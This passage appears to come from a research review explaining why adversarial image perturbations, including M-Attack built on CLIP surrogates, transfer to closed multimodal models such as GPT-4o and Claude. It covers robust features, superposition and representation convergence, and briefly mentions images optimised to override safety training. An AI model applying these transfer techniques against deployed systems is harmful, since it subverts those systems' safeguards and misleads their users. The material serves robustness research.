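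The attack had evidently added faint robust cues for the target, and a classifier could learn from them when nothing visible contradicted them. This slightly supports the humanlike explanation, because Goh found these cues in perturbations that normally look like noise. But it also confirms that such cues can't account for the 43.7% in the fixed-rule experiment.

Good accuracy after training on wrong labels isn't always evidence about perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered photos that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wrong labels can carry information if they come from a trained model's mistakes, since a model is more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a truck. Assigning the wrong labels by a fixed rule avoids this problem because each wrong label then depends only on the correct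 one, so information about the class the wrong label names must come from the altered pixels.

### Features that depend on the training method

Ilyas and colleagues tested only classifiers that learned from labelled photos. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust features. They used classifiers trained with labels to decide which patterns to keep. They then trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning (matching different views of the same photo), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise.

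Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy on the altered images by its accuracy on ordinary photos. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version, even though the non-robust images worked well for training with labels. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

Their transfer tests showed the same divide. Perturbations transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when those networks had the same design.

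If that held for multimodal models, perturbations made with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, should rarely mislead a model whose encoder was trained differently. But an attack with two DINOv2 encoders succeeded on GPT-4o 91% of the time, as described earlier. If GPT-4o's encoder learned partly from captions, the perturbations must have relied on features that don't depend on the training method. In Li and colleagues' tests, the features that fit this description were the robust ones, which also look meaningful to people. This is one of the better arguments for the humanlike explanation.

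It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the encoder. The networks that Li and colleagues studied were also much smaller and learned from far fewer photos. Encoders that learn from hundreds of millions of images could pick up the same subtle patterns however they are trained. The dependence on patch size described earlier counts against an explanation based purely on humanlike features.

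Li and colleagues also found that the features described as robust were not very robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on such images produces a robust classifier. Under a stronger attack, however, classifiers trained on these images with labels showed only limited robustness, and networks trained in the other three ways showed hardly any. A network can therefore learn from images full of recognisable shapes and still change its answer when an image is slightly altered, so it may not use the shapes as people do.

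### Slightly robust surrogates

If shared humanlike features drive transfer, a surrogate that relies more on them should produce better perturbations. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with ResNet-50 classifiers that had learned to withstand perturbations of different sizes. They altered 1,000 photos towards random target classes with the usual budget of 16. The table shows how often three other models gave the target label:

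| Surrogate | VGG16 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Slightly robust (0.1) | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| More robust (1) | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The numbers in brackets are the sizes of the perturbations used in training. Size here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that used the whole budget of 16 on every value of a 224-by-224-pixel image would have a size of about 24. Even the "more robust" surrogate had therefore learned to withstand only very small changes, but this was enough to raise the success rate on CLIP from almost zero to more than a quarter.

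Springer and colleagues then used an attack closer to those used on closed models. It alters an image to match the internal features of a target image instead of a class label. They measured how similar the altered image's features were to the target's in other networks. For the vision transformer, the cosine similarity was 0.07 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.21 with a moderately robust one, and 0.09 with the most robust one, which was trained to withstand perturbations of size 5.

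They conclude that ordinary networks have surprisingly few features in common with one another, but that slightly robust networks share features with all of them. The drop for the most robust surrogate probably occurs because it ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use. Very robust networks may also be harder to mislead within the perturbation budget, in which case the attack would achieve less even on the surrogate itself.

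These results favour a mixture of the two explanations. Making the surrogate more robust improves transfer up to a point, which shouldn't happen if only non-robust features transferred. But the most robust surrogate does worse than some less robust ones, when one would expect it to do at least as well if only the most humanlike features transferred. The best surrogates seem to be those that ignore the most fragile patterns but still respond to many that human vision is less sensitive to.

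#### Do crops and ensembles have the same effect?

M-Attack transfers well although its surrogates are ordinary CLIP encoders. One hypothesis is that cropping and ensembles select much the same features as slightly robust training. Robust training makes the network less sensitive to fragile patterns, whereas cropping and ensembles filter those patterns out of the perturbation.

None of these studies tested the hypothesis directly. Springer and colleagues expected ensembles of slightly robust networks to work even better, but lacked the computing power to try them. They randomly transformed the image at each step for both ordinary and robust surrogates, and robustness still made a large difference. Random transformations therefore don't completely replace robust training, although M-Attack's crops might filter more strongly.

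A direct test would compare M-Attack's transfer when it uses ordinary CLIP encoders and when it uses slightly robust ones. If cropping already selects the features that robust encoders use, switching to those encoders should add little. A second test would send M-Attack's images to an open multimodal model with a robust encoder. Springer and colleagues found that perturbations from ordinary surrogates didn't mislead robust classifiers, while those from robust surrogates misled them much more often. If M-Attack's images misled such a model, cropping would have selected features that even robust networks use.

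Suitable models now exist. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA with encoders adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned images. Under strong attacks, these models' accuracy in answering questions about images was on average 11.7 percentage points higher than that of versions whose robust encoders had to stay close to the original CLIP. They mainly used attacks with full access to the model, so their results don't show how well perturbations transfer to these models.

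But they do provide some indirect support for the idea that cropping acts as a filter. An ordinary LLaVA's performance on the altered images was almost zero, but it rose to about the level of the robust models when the images were randomly transformed first. The attacker had computed the perturbations without those transformations, so most of the perturbations evidently depended on the exact arrangement of pixels. M-Attack's cropping removes such patterns from the start.

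### Why some gradients look meaningful

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why robust networks tend to have perceptually aligned gradients. They start from the idea that real photos occupy only a small region, which they call the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrays. Small changes that turn one plausible photo into another stay on the manifold, while nearly all other changes, such as adding random static, lead off it.

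They compare two quantities. One is the share of a model's sensitivity to random noise that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. The other is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. With $u$ for the noise, $u_{\text{off}}$ for its off-manifold part, $g$ for the gradient and $g_{\text{on}}$ for its on-manifold part, the two are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\|g-g_{\text{on}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

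Srinivas and colleagues prove that, when noise is very small, the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold equals the share of the output variance caused by off-manifold noise. For example, if real photos differ only in the first pixel and a model computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$, its gradient is (3, 4), so $4^2/(3^2+4^2)$, or 64%, of the squared length points off the manifold. Independent noise of equal variance in both pixels changes the output with a variance proportional to 25, of which 16, again 64%, comes from the second pixel. If training lowers the second weight from 4 to 0.5, both shares fall to about 3%, and the gradient points almost entirely towards other plausible photos.

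They argue that robust training has this effect because it penalises sensitivity in every direction, while the network must stay sensitive to the differences between real photos to classify them. The network can still classify photos if it loses sensitivity to off-manifold changes, which never occur in photos. In their experiments, models with relatively little off-manifold sensitivity also had gradients more like those of image generators, and they used this similarity to measure how meaningful the gradients look.

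This account fits the readable perturbations, but it doesn't establish that their features are humanlike. If real photos of cannons have a characteristic grain, adding that grain keeps the image on the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues assume that gradients look meaningful when they highlight only the parts of an image that distinguish the classes. A subtle pattern on the cannon's surface would be in one of those parts and still mean nothing to a person. The theory distinguishes patterns that occur in real photos from those that don't, but the dispute about closed models is mostly about which of the real patterns matter.

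The account also suggests how an ordinary encoder can produce readable perturbations. Srinivas and colleagues note that averaging a model's gradients over many noisy copies of an image makes pictures of the gradients clearer, because the average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. M-Attack-V2 averages over crops, which similarly gives the gradient of an encoder averaged over many views. This smoothed encoder could have perceptually aligned gradients even if the original encoder doesn't. A cannon visible in the perturbation would then be evidence about the smoothed encoder, but the closed model receives the image without the attacker's smoothing.

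### Features in overlapping directions

Two recent papers attribute adversarial examples to how networks store features. A network usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A 500-dimensional space has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, so a network that needs more features must let some overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works on ordinary images because so few features are active at once that they rarely interfere much.

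An attacker can make many features interfere at once. If the direction for "cannon" has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 other features, activating one at a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the cannon reading. Activating all 200 adds 1, as much as a real cannon might. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this is why perturbations usually look like noise, since they consist of small amounts of many features whose only connection to the target is that the network stores them in overlapping directions.

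Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and training networks to withstand attacks reduced their superposition. For ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they estimated the active features with a separate network trained to break the activations into parts. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make ResNet-18 more robust.

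Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation should succeed best. In their simplest network, each class has its own inputs, and the network compresses them into a space with fewer dimensions than classes. To move the network from source class $j$ to target class $k$, the best change to the inputs of class $i$ is

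$$\delta_i \;\propto\; v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores class $i$. An input that has nothing to do with either class should therefore change too, as long as its direction overlaps with one of theirs more than with the other. The perturbations that a standard attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random ones.

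The formula also suggests how much a visible target could contribute (the following calculation is not from the paper). Suppose there are $M$ directions of length 1, spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, and the source and target directions are at right angles. The effect of each input on the outcome is proportional to $\delta_i^2$. The source and target inputs each contribute 1, and the total over all inputs is $2M/m$, so the share of the source and target is

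$$\frac{2}{2M/m} = \frac{m}{M}$$

When there are ten times as many features as dimensions, the inputs for the source and target change more than any others, but they account for only a tenth of the effect. The rest comes from small amounts of unrelated features, though a person who inspected the perturbation might well notice the target first. Pixels aren't features, so the figure doesn't apply directly to photographs. But it shows that a perturbation can contain a real trace of the target that helps mislead the model, even when most of the effect comes from other features.

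Superposition can also explain transfer. Stevinson and colleagues found that a network's arrangement of feature directions depends partly on which features tend to occur together in the training data, so networks trained on similar data can have similar overlaps between directions. In their small networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, but these models were classifiers trained on small image collections, and most had an artificially narrow layer.

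The implications for M-Attack depend on how similar the overlaps are across large encoders. If the overlaps differ, an ensemble should remove most of the interference and leave mainly the target's own features, so the perturbations that transfer best should also be the most readable. If large encoders arrange their features in nearly the same way, the interference also transfers, and the visible cannon might contribute relatively little to transfer.

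### Shared behaviour and shared internals

Transfer shows that two models respond to the same patterns in an image, but not that they represent those patterns in the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) proves this with two networks that always give the same output for the same image but store their features in different directions. Every attack on the image therefore transfers perfectly. An attack that changes the internal activations directly usually fails on the second network, because that network stores the targeted features in an unrelated direction.

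If the second network's directions are a random rotation of the first's, and $H$ is the number of dimensions, the attack typically has about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of its original effect in magnitude, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. With 512 dimensions, that is about 3.5%.

Gupta and colleagues found the same difference in ten image classifiers of identical design, trained from different random starting points. Perturbations added to the image transferred well, but those added to internal layers rarely did, except occasionally at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once had no clear effect on transfer, whereas M-Attack works much better with an ensemble. M-Attack's surrogates differ in size, patch grid and training data, so its ensemble has more encoder-specific detail to remove.

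One of their motivations was that images optimised to override safety training had failed to transfer between open multimodal models. They attribute this to the adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. After this conversion, no two of the models they compared represented images similarly, so an image acts almost like a change to internal activations.

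M-Attack's perturbations transfer despite the adapters, probably because they are computed only through the encoder and move the image's embedding towards that of a real photo, such as one of a cannon. Every model's adapter has learned to handle photos of cannons, so each can convert the result into a form its language model can use. An attack computed through a whole model can instead exploit a pattern that only that model's adapter passes on as intended. For M-Attack's perturbations to transfer, the closed model's encoder must respond to them roughly as it would to a cannon, but its internal directions don't have to match CLIP's.

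#### Are models converging?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As models grow and learn from more data, the hypothesis says, their internal representations become more alike because they all represent the same world. If this is true, transfer between CLIP and closed models is unsurprising, and the features these models share should increasingly be real properties of objects.

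The measurements by Gupta and colleagues are mixed on this. Activations from independently developed language models had almost no similarity when compared directly, with an average cosine of less than 0.05. But this measure depends on which directions a model happens to use. A measure that ignores rotations gave values from about 0.4 to 0.99 across pairs of models, where 1 is a perfect match. It is also more relevant to superposition, because rotating all of a model's directions together doesn't change how much they overlap. In multimodal models with the same language model, image representations differed at the adapter but became similar again by the last layer.

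Even if encoders converge on similar representations of ordinary photos, they may respond differently to altered ones, because they haven't been trained on such images. Li and colleagues point out that networks trained in different ways all produce representations that work well on real photos, yet perturbations transfer poorly between them. For example, two encoders could represent every photo of a cannon in much the same way and still respond differently to a photo of a turtle with a faint pattern added.

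Even complete convergence wouldn't make the shared features humanlike. If a certain grain in an image really helps identify cannons, larger models should all learn it, and they might become more alike by relying on patterns that people can't see. The results on closed models also don't show a steady trend towards convergence. M-Attack has become more successful on Claude but less successful on OpenAI's models, though new defences could also explain that drop.
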